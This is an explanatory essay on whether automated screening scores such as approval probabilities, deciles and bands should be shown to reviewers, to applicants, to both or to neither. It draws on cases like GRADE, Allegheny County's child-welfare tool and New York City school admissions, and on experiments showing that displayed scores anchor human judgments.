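# Should automated screening systems show approval odds to reviewers and applicants?

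## What an approval probability is and who might see it

A screening system is software that scores, ranks or sorts applications before or while a person decides them. Employers use these systems on CVs, lenders on loan requests, universities on student applications, and public agencies on benefit claims and permit applications. A human reviewer (the person who decides an application or recommends a decision) usually has the final say. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) cites a 2020 industry survey in which 41% of US firms used algorithms to predict worker fit, and adds that algorithms still rarely make the final hiring decision.

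Many of these systems produce an approval probability, an estimate from 0 to 100% of how likely reviewers are to approve a given application. "Approval odds" is the everyday name for the same number. Other systems produce a rank, a mark out of five or a coloured bar. "Score" covers all of these outputs, whether or not they can be read as a probability.

Once an organisation has such a score, it must decide who can see it. A reviewer could use the score to find the files that need the most thought, or could simply follow it. An applicant could use it to avoid a hopeless application, or to work out which phrases raise it. The right choice depends partly on what the score measures, which is less obvious than it seems.

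### From past applications to a score

Builders begin with a table of past cases. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) compares it to a spreadsheet in which each row is a worker the firm hired and one or more columns record how that worker performed. People choose which rows to include, which characteristics to collect, and which column the system should predict. A fitting procedure looks for the combination of characteristics that best reproduces that column, and the screener then applies that combination to new applicants.

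GRADE, which the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin built for its PhD applications, is an old but unusually well documented example. (The department stopped using it in early 2020, according to Texas Standard's *UT Quietly Ends Use of Algorithm to Evaluate Computer Science PhD Applicants*.) Waters and Miikkulainen (2013) explain in *GRADE* that for the 2013 season they used 1,467 applications from the previous four years, each labeled admitted or rejected. Software turned every file into 427 numbers, including grades, test scores, the past admission record of the applicant's university and measures of the wording of the recommendation letters. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then gave each number a weight. Most of the weights were zero, so only 58 of the numbers counted.

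For a new applicant the system multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results to get a total z, and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A total of zero gives 50%, and a total of about −0.85 gives 30%.

### Approval is not the same as success

GRADE predicted the committee's decision, but its designers wrote that it would "estimate the quality of new applicants". This confusion is common. The chance that reviewers will approve an applicant is different from the chance that the applicant will do well if approved (finish the degree, repay the loan, perform in the job). A system can predict approvals very accurately by copying every mistake the reviewers make.

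Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, traces the confusion to measurement. Hiring tools are supposed to assess whether an applicant would succeed, but success is subjective and hard to record, so past hiring decisions often stand in for it. She recalls the failures of Amazon's recruiting algorithm, which penalised applications from women's colleges, and an algorithm at St George's Medical School, which learned from earlier admissions decisions and screened out women and racial minorities. The trouble with the St George's score may have been that it predicted the school's selectors' decisions quite accurately.

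The gap between the two targets can be very wide. Li and colleagues studied applicants for professional jobs at one Fortune 500 firm. Among those interviewed, they found almost no relationship between how likely a human screener was to pick an applicant and whether the firm eventually hired that person. Hiring is itself a later approval, made with more information, and provides little direct evidence of how well anyone did the job. The firm had job-performance ratings for only a small subset of hires. In that subset, models trained on eventual hiring tracked the ratings better than a model trained to imitate the recruiters, a result Li and colleagues call suggestive.

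The main reason not to train on success is missing data. A lender never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid. Outcomes exist only for approved cases, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025) compares the options and notes that past reviewers' marks are plentiful, although training on actual job performance gives the most accurate prediction of true quality.

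Approval is sometimes also the defensible target. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) built scores for a selective US university and chose to predict admission, partly because later grades would not capture the several goals a university has when it puts together a class. That reasoning holds up for their tool, which was meant to help staff divide their attention.

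Someone deciding whether to apply wants to know how likely the office is to approve, and an approval probability estimates that. For a reviewer, the same number is a forecast of what their own office usually does, and it is evidence of merit only to the extent that past reviewers judged merit well.

### What 30% means in one office

Suppose an office receives 1,000 applications a year and approves 200. Its base rate, the share of all applications approved, is 20%. Its screening system gave 100 past applications a 30% probability of approval, and reviewers had approved 30 of them before anyone in the office saw a score. The system is therefore calibrated at that level, meaning that the predicted approval rate is about the same as the actual rate.

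We can rank the whole year's applications by score and divide them into ten equal groups, or deciles, with 10 the highest. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that all applications in a decile have the same score and that calibration is exact.

| Decile (100 applications each) | Approval probability | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75% | 75 |
| 9 | 45% | 45 |
| 8 | 30% | 30 |
| 7 | 18% | 18 |
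| 6 | 12% | 12 |
| 5 | 8% | 8 |
| 4 | 5% | 5 |
| 3 | 4% | 4 |
| 2 | 2% | 2 |
| 1 | 1% | 1 |
| All | 20% | 200 |

An approval probability of 30% for an applicant in the eighth decile means that reviewers approved three in ten past applications that were similar to hers in the ways the system records. Her chance of approval is one and a half times the average applicant's, but she is still more likely to be rejected than approved.

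The 30% is the share of the 100 past applications that reviewers approved, not the share of the requirements she meets or her chance of doing well if the office approves her. Her own chance of approval may differ if her file contains something the system does not record. Suppose that 50 of the 100 applications came with a strong reference, which the system does not record, and that reviewers approved 25 of those 50 but only 5 of the rest. The 30% is correct for the whole group, but the better figure is 50% for an applicant with a strong reference and 10% for one without. A reviewer who opens the file can see which figure applies to her. GRADE, for example, had no data on publications or awards, and Waters and Miikkulainen report that reviewers were told to pay particular attention to them.

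The 30% figure is also based on past conditions. If the office's budget halves and it can approve only 100 applications next year, that figure will be too high.

A system can be well calibrated without being useful. One that gave every applicant in this office a 20% chance of approval would be perfectly calibrated but would help nobody. Accuracy, the share of decisions that a system predicts correctly, can also be misleading, since a rule that predicts rejection for everyone is right 80% of the time here. GRADE predicted 87.1% of the committee's decisions in 2013, but the committee admitted only 92 of 588 applicants, so predicting rejection for everyone would have scored 84.4%, as GRADE's designers pointed out. GRADE was most useful for the lowest-ranked applicants, where it could identify about half of the eventual rejections with almost no mistakes.

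Another reason not to treat 30% as a fact about the applicant is that equally accurate models can give the same person different scores, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Lee and colleagues trained two models with the same method and the same kinds of information, one on a single year of applications and the other on two years. On past applications held back for testing, the models ranked a randomly chosen admitted applicant above a randomly chosen rejected one 86.9% and 87.8% of the time. Yet they placed 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants in the experiment in different deciles, and the average gap across the whole pool was about one and a half deciles. They disagreed most in the middle of the range. In the example office, an equally accurate second system might well give our applicant 18% or 45%, and it too could be calibrated.

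### Three displays in use

The admissions officers in that experiment saw a decile from 1 to 10 beside each applicant's materials, not a percentage. The decile was a rough guide to which files to read early or not to overlook, and no score automatically admitted or eliminated anyone. Which of the two models' scores the officers saw made no detectable difference to admission. *Evaluating a Learned Admission-Prediction Model as a Replacement for Standardized Tests* (Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims, 2023) had earlier proposed a model from the same family, trained on past admissions, to sort large pools once fewer applicants sent in test scores.

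A decile is a rank, but it is easy to misread as a probability. The university admitted 5.44% of the applicants in the experiment, or roughly 1,060 people, and each decile held nearly 2,000. Even if every admitted applicant had come from the top decile, a score of 10 would have meant about a 54% chance of admission. In the example office, the applicant with a 30% probability would appear as an 8 out of 10.

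The second display comes from child protection in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) describe a screen that shows a score from 1 to 20 on a dial, next to a chart of the predicted rate of placement outside the home at every score. The model uses 460 predictors. Children with scores below 9 had less than a 5% chance of placement within two years, and children with a score of 20 had a 35% chance. Without the chart, a caseworker who saw "20 out of 20" could easily assume that removal was close to certain, when about two in three such children stay at home.

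In Douglas County, nobody is applying for anything and a high score is bad news. The case is therefore good evidence of how professionals read a score at work, but poor evidence of what applicants would do with one. The caseworkers rarely changed a decision because of the score. The score also has a common flaw, because it predicts placement, which officials decide and which is only a proxy for harm to the child.

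In New York City, families applying to high schools see one, two or three orange bars beside most programmes, for a low, medium or high chance of an offer. According to New York City Public Schools' *Chances of an Offer*, high means an expected 99% chance, medium means about half of students should receive an offer, and low means a 1% chance. A central procedure, not a reviewer, matches students to programmes using their ranked choices, the schools' priorities and a random number, so economists could estimate the chances by re-running the previous year's match 1,000 times with small variations and counting how often each type of student got an offer. Programmes that use auditions or their own assessments show no prediction.

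Bands like these are easy to understand but lose some detail. *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion* (Chiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the cut-offs as at least 99% for high and under 1% for low. If medium covers everything in between, a student with a 5% chance and a student with a 95% chance see the same two bars.

### Who sees the score, when, and in what form

An organisation can show the score to reviewers (as in the admissions office and Douglas County), to applicants (as in New York), to both, or to neither. A score can affect decisions even when nobody sees it. In 2012 the Texas committee tested GRADE without showing reviewers its output, but when the system and the first reviewer both favoured rejection, nobody reviewed the file further.

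Timing is a separate question for each audience. A reviewer can see the score before opening the file, alongside it, or only after recording their own judgment. Seeing it before or alongside the file may cause anchoring, in which a number seen first pulls later judgments toward it. A reviewer who would have put an applicant's prospects at 60% might settle on 45% after seeing a score of 30%.

Applicants can learn their odds before they apply, while they can still go elsewhere or change what they submit. If they learn them afterwards, they can mainly use them to correct an error, contest a refusal or prepare another attempt. Applicants can raise their scores through improvement, which means becoming better qualified, such as by gaining a year of relevant experience, or correcting a real error. They can also do it through gaming, which means changing what the system measures without changing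 what it is meant to measure, such as by copying the advertisement's keywords into a CV.

The same prediction can be shown as a percentage, a decile, a band or a list of reasons. If the example office labelled deciles 6 to 8 "medium", the label would cover applicants with predicted probabilities from 12% to 30%. Their actual approval rate would be 20%, the same as the base rate. GRADE converted its probabilities into marks out of five that resembled a human reviewer's. An applicant in the middle of the pool got about 3.5, which looked respectable but was classed as a likely rejection under the new process.

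GRADE also listed each applicant's two strongest and two weakest attributes as reasons for the probability. To find them, the software replaced one attribute at a time with other applicants' values and measured how much the probability changed on average. Such reasons explain the model's output but don't show what a committee member would think of the file.

Three more terms describe how reviewers use a score. Automation bias is following a machine's output when other available information shows it to be wrong, as when a reviewer rejects an applicant for a low score even though a document in the file resolves the concern behind the score. An override is a reviewer's decision that departs from the score or recommendation. An advisory output is a score or recommendation that the reviewer is formally free to disregard. GRADE's marks, the admissions deciles and the Douglas County scores were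 all advisory.

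## The main positions and their strongest arguments

An organisation with a score can show it to both reviewers and applicants, to reviewers only, to applicants only or to nobody. It can also decide not to predict approval at all. Three of these positions have well-documented defenders. Some law professors and job seekers want scores shown openly, a county government defends its practice of showing them only to staff, and some computer scientists object to the predictions themselves. Examples of showing scores only to applicants, or to nobody, are easier to find than arguments for doing so, so the case for each is partly reconstructed from reasons people have given for similar practices.

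### Show both parties

Citron and Pasquale, both law professors, asked in *The Scored Society* (2014) what an organisation owes to the people it scores. Their main example was the US credit score.

Citron and Pasquale argue that firms that produce scores hold a power over people's lives that resembles a government's, because a score can keep someone from a loan, a job or a flat. Governments have long had to account for how they use such power. When a US agency decides against someone, constitutional law requires it to give notice of the issues, the evidence and the way it reaches its decision, partly because clear notice makes factual errors less likely. Citron and Pasquale accept that this duty does not bind private credit bureaus under current law, but they argue that the values behind it still apply, because scores can be wrong or arbitrary, and someone who cannot find out how a firm scored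 her will struggle to show that it made a mistake. They conclude that people should at least have "a meaningful form of notice and a chance to challenge" scores that harm their chances of credit, work or housing. *Big Data and Due Process* (Crawford and Schultz, 2014) argues for similar rights for people whom big-data systems judge privately and often in secret.

Citron and Pasquale argue that people need more than their score. American consumers could already obtain their credit scores, along with four "key factors" behind them. But factors such as "too many revolving accounts" appear even for people with high scores, and the law did not require anyone to tell consumers how much each factor counted. Citron and Pasquale imagine a woman with a bill that is 30 days overdue. She can pay now with a payday loan at a very high interest rate, or work overtime and pay in 40 days. The loan may be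 worth it if letting the bill reach 60 days would lower her score by 100 points, but probably not if it would lower it by only five. They want people to be able to inspect and correct the underlying data, learn when a firm passes their score to a decision-maker, and see how hypothetical changes would affect it. They also want regulators to test scoring systems for bias, because people can't detect it from their own scores.

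By this standard, telling an applicant in the example office that she has a 30% chance of approval achieves little. She also needs to know that the system has no record of her strong reference.

The argument for showing the score to the reviewer too is based on accountability. Citron and Pasquale want a human reviewer to be able to "respond to serious concerns" about a prediction's fairness or accuracy, and a reviewer who has never seen the score cannot do that. If she relies on a score that the applicant has not seen, she will never hear the objection that might have corrected it. This is a good argument for showing both parties the same score by the time of a complaint, but a weaker one for showing it to the reviewer before she decides, since she could record her own view first and still answer for the score later.

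Two Californian job seekers have made a similar case in court. Their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (Kistler and Bhaumik, 2026) alleges that Eightfold AI, a hiring-software company, scores applicants from 0 to 5 on their "likelihood of success" in a job. It also alleges that applicants have no meaningful chance to review or dispute the result before it informs the employer's decision. The plaintiffs want the law on consumer reports to apply. Eightfold rejects this account. A spokesperson said that the platform works with data from candidates and customers and does not build "secret dossiers" (Rumage, *These Job Seekers Say AI Unfairly Blocked Them From Work*, 2026).

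Erin Kistler, one of the two plaintiffs, told the New York Times, "I think I deserve to know what's being collected about me," and added that without feedback "I can't address the issues" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Job Seekers Sue Company Scanning Their Résumés Using AI*). Her first reason is about what she is entitled to, and it would hold even if she could do nothing to change her score. The second holds only if applicants can use what they learn. People who favour openness usually believe both, but evidence about how applicants behave bears only on the second.

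### Show reviewers only

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has made the fullest public case for giving a score to staff. Since 2016, its Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given call screeners a score from 1 to 20 when someone reports possible child neglect. The score reflects the estimated probability that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. Screeners then decide whether the county should investigate. According to the county's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, Rhema Vaithianathan led the research team that won the contract, and Emily Putnam-Hornstein was a member.

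The county argues that screeners have more records than they can read. In *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), the Allegheny County Department of Human Services says that intake staff make more than 80 of these decisions a day. Before the tool arrived, they had access to years of records but "could not efficiently access, review and make meaning of all available records". Screeners also decided differently from one another. As a group, they investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and dismissed one in four of the highest-risk ones. (If the model assigned those risk levels, as seems likely, the figures show that screeners disagreed with it but don't establish that they were wrong.) Erin Dalton, the department's director, told reporters that workers should not have to make some 15,000 such decisions a year "with incredibly imperfect information"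 (Medical Xpress, 2022).

The argument for showing reviewers the score is that a reviewer has to decide quickly, with more relevant records than she can read, and a model can take all of them into account. The reviewer also knows things the model does not, such as what the caller said, and she remains free to disregard the score. Showing it to her therefore adds information and takes nothing away. Critics mostly dispute this last step, because seeing the score may anchor her judgment to it.

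None of this explains why the family should not see the score as well. The county does not let families or their lawyers know the scores, according to an Associated Press report on the Pulitzer Center's website. The usual argument for keeping scores from the people they describe is that disclosure encourages gaming, and it comes mainly from credit scoring. Citron and Pasquale quote Odysseas Papadimitriou, who wrote on WalletBlog in 2012 that publishing credit-scoring formulas would "make it easier for people to game the system". He expected banks to respond by building more private scores that consumers could never see, which would reduce transparency.

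One argument against showing approval odds is that applicants would game the score. A score relies on signals that people mostly did not produce to raise their score. Once people know the signals, those with the most to gain will copy them, and the signals will stop separating good applicants from bad ones. This hurts good applicants, whose real strengths no longer stand out, so on this view secrecy protects honest applicants as much as it protects the organisation.

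Citron and Pasquale concede that some applicants might game a published formula. If everyone learned that the ideal number of credit accounts was four, the people most desperate for a loan might be the most likely to make sure they had four. But they reply that most credit signals are expensive to fake, and that credit bureaus have a commercial reason to keep their formulas private whether or not gaming is a real threat. They say that if scorers can show that publicity does harm, that might justify hiding the formula from the public, but never from regulators or from experts bound to confidentiality.

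Both sides are arguing about disclosing formulas, but a score reveals much less than a formula. An applicant who sees a score of 30% once learns almost nothing about how to raise it, so the gaming argument is weakest against showing a single score. It is strongest against the interactive tool that Citron and Pasquale recommend, because applicants could keep rewording their applications until the score went up.

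The case for secrecy is especially strong in fraud screening. Someone who knows which details of a benefit claim trigger an inspection can leave those details out, while an honest claimant has little need to know them in advance. But secrecy is much harder to defend after an accusation than before an inspection. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm that the Netherlands deployed in 2013 to detect welfare fraud. It led to false accusations against 30,000 parents. In many cases the underlying data were wrong, and the parents had no way to challenge the result.

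Only some of Allegheny's experience is relevant to applications. Its reasons for helping overloaded staff also apply to a recruiter with 500 CVs, but its secrecy towards families is less comparable. A parent cannot rewrite the county's records of past reports, so gaming is less of a risk than with a CV, which the applicant writes herself. The parent also has more at stake and no other county to turn to. Wang and colleagues argue that a system needs more justification when it hands out burdens, such as detention, than when it hands out opportunities, and that decision-makers should face more scrutiny when the people affected have fewer alternatives. By both standards, an employer has a better case than Allegheny for withholding a score.

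### Show applicants only

Applying takes time, sometimes costs money, and often means giving up the chance to apply somewhere else. The applicant knows her alternatives, but not how the office has treated people like her. The reviewer, who has the file open, needs the approval odds much less. If the odds help the applicant a great deal and the reviewer very little, and might bias the reviewer, then the system should show them only to the applicant.

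Canada offered applicants something close to approval odds. Citron and Pasquale describe an official online test in which would-be immigrants could enter different scenarios and see whether they would qualify for permanent residence. People in their thirties could find out how much it would help to learn French or earn a graduate degree. Some people over 60 could find out that they would fall short even if they did everything right, which is discouraging but could save them years of preparation. The test did not guarantee admission, and the government revised the criteria over time. It scored people against published criteria instead of estimating their probability of approval. New York City's orange bars do give applicants a forecast, but no reviewer handles the choices they cover, so there are no reviewers to hide the forecast from.

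Wang and colleagues oppose this kind of prediction, but one of their examples gives another reason for telling people their odds early. They imagine a state that replaces the minimum driving age with a statistical risk test. Families can no longer plan to buy a car, or to move somewhere that requires a drive to school, because they don't know when a teenager will pass. If a state did run such a test, showing families the odds could help them plan.

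On whether reviewers should see the odds, the best precedent is again in Allegheny County. Once a screener sends a report for investigation, the investigator who may visit the home never learns the score, "so as not to bias them", according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017). Showing the score only to screeners makes sense because they have just a phone call and a database to work from, while investigators can go and look. A reviewer who reads a whole application carefully is more like the investigator, and one who has 30 seconds for each CV is more like the screener. The case for hiding scores from reviewers therefore depends on how much time they have.

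Hiding scores from reviewers also makes it easier to keep checking the scores' accuracy. The example office could check its 30% figure against decisions that reviewers had made without seeing scores, and it can repeat that check every year if scores stay hidden. Once reviewers see the scores, it becomes hard to tell whether the model predicted their decisions or influenced them.

Showing the odds only to applicants greatly weakens the case for a right to challenge. A score the reviewer never sees cannot count against an applicant in the decision, but it can still do harm earlier if she sees it and decides not to apply. If the example office's applicants with strong references see 30% when their true odds are 50%, and don't apply as a result, the office never reviews their files or learns that the number misled them. Applicants-only disclosure therefore depends more than any other arrangement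 on telling people what the system leaves out.

### Show neither

An office can also hide the score from reviewers and applicants and use it for work that does not involve judging anyone. The score can help decide which files to read first, since order of arrival has no special merit, and which decisions to check, since the office cannot check them all.

Suppose the example office rechecks every rejection in the top decile of scores and every approval in the bottom five deciles. On the table's figures, that would be 25 rejections and 20 approvals, so a senior colleague could reread 45 files out of 1,000 and look for what the reviewer considered that the score left out. Some of those files would contain a strong reference, and others a mistake. The check only works if reviewers decided without seeing the score. If they had seen it and gone along with it, few decisions would look surprising,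 and the office would appear more consistent than its reviewers' independent judgments would have been.

The argument for this position is that reviewers' attention is scarce, that a prediction can direct it without replacing their judgment, and that their judgment is most valuable when it is independent. Allegheny County is a partial example, because its call screeners see the score but its investigators work without it. The score helps determine which families are investigated. The county's Department of Human Services says that, because investigators don't use the score, it "does not affect ultimate assessments of maltreatment".

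The county sometimes hides the score even from call screeners, but hiding a score can do little to limit its influence. When a report scores 18 or more and there is a child under 16 in the home, the screener sees "high-risk protocol" instead of a score, and the software selects an investigation by default. When a report scores 12 or less and every child is at least seven, the screener sees "low-risk protocol" and the default is to dismiss the report. Supervisors can override both defaults and regularly do, but a default probably still puts more pressure on a screener than seeing "18 out of 20" would.

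Queues have the same weakness. If the example office reads files from the highest score down and runs out of time halfway, it will have read 500 files and found 180 of the 200 people it would have approved. The other 20 will in effect be rejected because of their scores, without anyone reading their files or deciding that scores alone should rule them out. Kistler and Bhaumik similarly allege that employers who use Eightfold often discard low-ranked applications before anyone looks at them.

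The obvious fix is to read every file eventually, so that the score affects only how long people wait. That protects the 20 but gives up most of the time saved. If the office promises to read everything and then falls behind, applicants at the back of the queue have no way of knowing. As Citron and Pasquale point out, people can't challenge a scoring system they don't know exists, so an office that shows the score to neither reviewers nor applicants should at least tell applicants that it uses one.

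### Do not predict approval at all

The four positions so far assume that the score is worth having. Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan dispute that. They criticise what they call predictive optimization, in which an organisation uses machine learning to predict someone's future and then makes a decision about that person based on the prediction. In their 2023 draft, they call this practice "presumptively illegitimate". In the abstract of the version published in 2024, they make the milder claim that its problems cause it "to fail on its own terms".

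Their argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Organisations justify these systems by claiming that they are accurate, fair and efficient, and the public has accepted them on that basis.
2. Seven flaws undermine those claims.
3. The flaws come from the way developers build any such system, so engineers cannot remove them without giving up what made prediction attractive.
4. Developers should therefore have to show that a new system escapes the flaws, and critics should not have to prove harm each time.

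Several of the flaws concern the prediction itself. It may be a poor guide to action, as when a college spends money trying to keep a student who is likely to leave only because she is moving to another city. It may measure the wrong thing, as when arrests are used to measure crime. The model may have been built on data from a different population. In some places that use one American bail score, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in the data used to build the score. And people's lives may be hard to predict. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that a simple model with two pieces of information did about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending that had access to 137.

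The remaining flaws concern the people being screened. When two groups have different underlying rates of the outcome, a calibrated system generally cannot give both the same rate of false alarms. People need a way to contest mistakes, but explaining decisions and hearing appeals takes staff time, which uses up the savings that justified the system. People also change their behaviour in response to a measure, which makes the measure worse.

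To test this, Wang and colleagues went through 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and studied eight closely. They found at least partial evidence of every flaw in every system. The result is striking but limited, because they picked the eight for their importance and not at random, and for one of them, a life-insurance tool, the evidence was only partial on all seven points. They attribute the gaps in evidence largely to companies' secrecy. Their argument depends mostly on the claim that the flaws arise from the method itself, and a developer who answered all seven points would have met their challenge. They also accept that low-stakes uses, such as targeting holiday advertisements, need much less justification.

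Wang and colleagues' definition leaves out many of the systems discussed here. For example, they exclude a college model trained on admissions officers' past decisions, which they call "automating judgment", because it imitates decisions and does not predict a future outcome. GRADE and the admissions deciles belong in that category, whereas a score for "likelihood of success" in a job, such as the one Eightfold is alleged to produce, fits the definition much better. Wang and colleagues also criticize the excluded systems, arguing that a model of past judgments inherits every weakness of those judgments except inconsistency.

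Most of the seven flaws also seem to apply to approval scores. One becomes smaller because the office has a recorded decision for every past applicant, so approval scores avoid the selective labels problem. Another, measuring the wrong thing, matters mainly if someone reads the score as a sign of merit.

For anyone who accepts the argument, the choice of display is minor. Showing applicants the score makes it easier to contest and easier to game, and hiding it makes both harder. Neither choice corrects a model that predicts the wrong thing, relies on old data or makes more errors for some groups than others. Display becomes important only if an organisation uses the model anyway. Wang and colleagues think people should then have access to the data about them and to details of the model, which is close to Citron and Pasquale's position.

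They also suggest replacements, some of which make the odds visible without any prediction. Under a partial lottery, an office publishes a minimum standard and draws at random among everyone who meets it. If 400 of the 1,000 applicants in the example office qualify for its 200 places, each of them has exactly a 50% chance, and the office can tell them so. Another option is to return to published categories, such as an income limit for a benefit. Applicants can check whether they qualify, but such rules are often crude, and organised groups can lobby for their own category. Wang and colleagues add that lotteries may not suit decisions like bail, where people have a stronger claim to equal treatment.

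One of two good replies to this position is that it may compare prediction with an ideal. Allegheny's department insists on comparing its tool with what came before it, when hurried staff had records they could not get through. Wang and colleagues agree that human judgment is noisy, costly and biased, so the disagreement is largely over which alternative a score must outperform and who must prove that it does.

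The other reply concerns applicants. Kleinberg and colleagues, economists and computer scientists whom Wang and colleagues criticise, defended prediction with the example of an umbrella. Carrying one does not change the weather, so a forecast of rain is all you need to decide. Wang and colleagues answer that very few real policy decisions are like that. An applicant's decision whether to apply is close, however, because it has almost no effect on how the office treats applicants like her. (If thousands of people act on the same forecast, the pool changes and the comparison no longer holds.) The case against prediction is therefore much stronger for scores that inform decisions about people than for odds that help people make their own decisions.

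### Where the five views part

Better evidence could settle some of these disagreements, but not all of them. Citron and Pasquale regard secret scoring as a threat to human dignity, and an experiment showing that applicants rarely make good use of their scores would not refute that objection.

| Question | Kind | How the views divide |
|---|---|---|
| Does a reviewer decide better with the score than with the file alone? | Factual | Reviewers only: yes, when she cannot read all the records. Applicants only, and neither: no, because the number biases her. |
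| Do applicants who see a score mostly game it, or mostly correct errors and improve? | Factual | Reviewers only: they game it. Both parties: they correct and improve, since many signals are costly to fake. |
| Do odds help people decide where to apply? | Factual | Applicants only: yes. Opponents expect some good applicants to give up because of misleading odds. |
| Can a score order the queue without deciding cases? | Factual | Neither: yes, if someone reads every file. Both parties: not reliably, so people at the back need to know about it. |
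| Can a model predict what the organisation really cares about? | Factual | Do not predict: rarely well enough. Reviewers only: well enough to help overloaded staff. |
| Is a person entitled to see her score even if it does her no practical good? | Moral | Both parties: yes. Reviewers only: no, if disclosure would make the score worse for everyone. |
| What should a score have to beat? | Moral and factual | Reviewers only: the decisions staff made without it. Do not predict: its developer's own claims, and alternatives such as lotteries. |
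| Who has to prove the case? | Moral | Do not predict: whoever wants to use the score. Both parties: whoever wants to keep it secret. |

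## Anchoring and over-reliance in experiments, and what timing and format change

The argument for showing reviewers a score depends on the claim that it adds information without taking anything away. Researchers have tested that claim mostly in short online experiments, many of them about bail or reoffending rather than applications. These experiments are poor evidence of what makes a good admissions or lending decision, but better evidence of how seeing a score affects a person's estimate.

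### How a number changes a judgment

The best-known effect is anchoring. People tend to start from a number they have seen and adjust too little, even when the number is irrelevant. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had people spin a rigged wheel and then guess what share of the United Nations' members were African countries. The typical guess was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

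A score can also lead reviewers to stop looking for other evidence. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two errors that can result. In an error of commission, the familiar form of automation bias, someone adopts a wrong output. In an error of omission, someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a reviewer might not open the page showing that a high-scoring applicant's licence has expired.

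Showing a score can shift attention towards whatever it measures, and this effect is the hardest to notice. A public loan programme may exist to help poor households as well as to get its money back. If every file shows a default risk but no comparable measure of need, a loan officer may start to give default more weight. Her decisions would then change even if she estimated the risk accurately.

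### Weight on advice, and why it is not over-reliance

Researchers measure the pull of a score with a ratio called weight on advice:

weight on advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − advice)

Suppose a reviewer puts an applicant's chance of approval at 50%, sees a score of 30% and revises her estimate to 42%. She has moved 8 of a possible 20 points, so the weight she gives the score is 0.4. The weight would be 0 if she ignored the score and 1 if she adopted it. Rosbach and colleagues report that people move about 30% of the way towards outside advice on average, and that general practitioners in one study moved 54% of the way towards an AI's estimate of cancer risk.

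The ratio is unreliable when the reviewer's first estimate is close to the score. A reviewer who starts at 50%, sees 49% and ends at 45% gets a weight of 5, though the score may not have influenced her. If she starts at 49%, the ratio is undefined. Some researchers drop such cases, and some clip every value to between 0 and 1, which hides people who overshot the advice or moved away from it.

A weight of 0.4 does not show that anyone relied on the score too much. If advice is honest and independent of the first estimate, a weight of about 0.5 is usually sensible, but approval scores are often not independent, because the model and the reviewer draw on much of the same file. Suppose two reviewers in the example office each start at 50%, see a score of 30% and settle on 42%, which is a weight of 0.4. The first has read her applicant's strong reference, and his true chance is 50%, so the score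 has made her estimate worse. The second was hurried, and her applicant has no strong reference and a true chance of 10%. The score has improved her estimate, but she should have moved much further.

The test of over-reliance is whether a reviewer follows wrong scores as readily as right ones. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, applied a version of this test to crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. Participants used a risk score to help them predict whether defendants would break their bail terms or whether borrowers would default, and the researchers varied how they presented the score. Almost every variation made predictions more accurate. But participants could not judge how accurate the score or their own predictions were under any variation, and they did not adjust their reliance to the score's performance.

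Algorithmic advice that improves accuracy on average can still make many individual predictions worse. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) reanalyzed the bail predictions from the most successful variation. In 36% of them, the participant's unaided estimate had been strictly more accurate than the algorithm's. In about a third of those cases, or roughly one in nine predictions overall, seeing the algorithm's figure made the participant's answer worse.

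### What happens when the number changes

The clearest evidence that scores anchor people comes from experiments that change the score but not the case. Vaccaro (2019), in *Algorithms in Human Decision-Making*, did this with COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. Crowdworkers rated the risk of 40 real defendants from Broward County, Florida. One group saw each defendant's COMPAS score lowered by three points, and the other saw it raised by three, on a scale that stopped at 10. Ratings averaged 3.88 in the first group and 5.96 in the second, so a difference of at most six points in the displayed score moved ratings by about two. (Vaccaro reports the difference as 42.3%, which is the gap divided by the midpoint of the two averages. The low group's average was 35% below the high group's.) Participants noticed the influence only some of the time.

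A companion experiment showed participants the real COMPAS scores and found that they made almost no difference to accuracy. It had 225 participants in three equal groups. Those who saw only a short profile of each defendant predicted reoffending correctly 54.2% of the time, and those who also saw the COMPAS score were correct 51.0% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. COMPAS alone was correct 65.0% of the time.

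Genuine scores may have moved some answers in the right direction and others in the wrong one, with little net effect on accuracy. This is more plausible than participants ignoring the score, which the experiment with altered scores makes unlikely. Vaccaro also found that participants who saw genuine scores produced more favourable outcomes for white defendants relative to Black defendants. An organisation that checked only overall accuracy would have missed this difference.

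These were lay people with no knowledge of criminal justice, whereas Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 trained pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate beside each image. The AI improved their performance overall, but bad advice also led them to abandon correct answers for wrong ones at a rate of about 7%, within the 6% to 11% found in earlier medical studies. The AI's estimate influenced the final estimate nearly as much as the expert's own earlier judgment did. Since no one repeated the task without the AI, some of the reversals may have occurred because people can judge the same image differently the second time.

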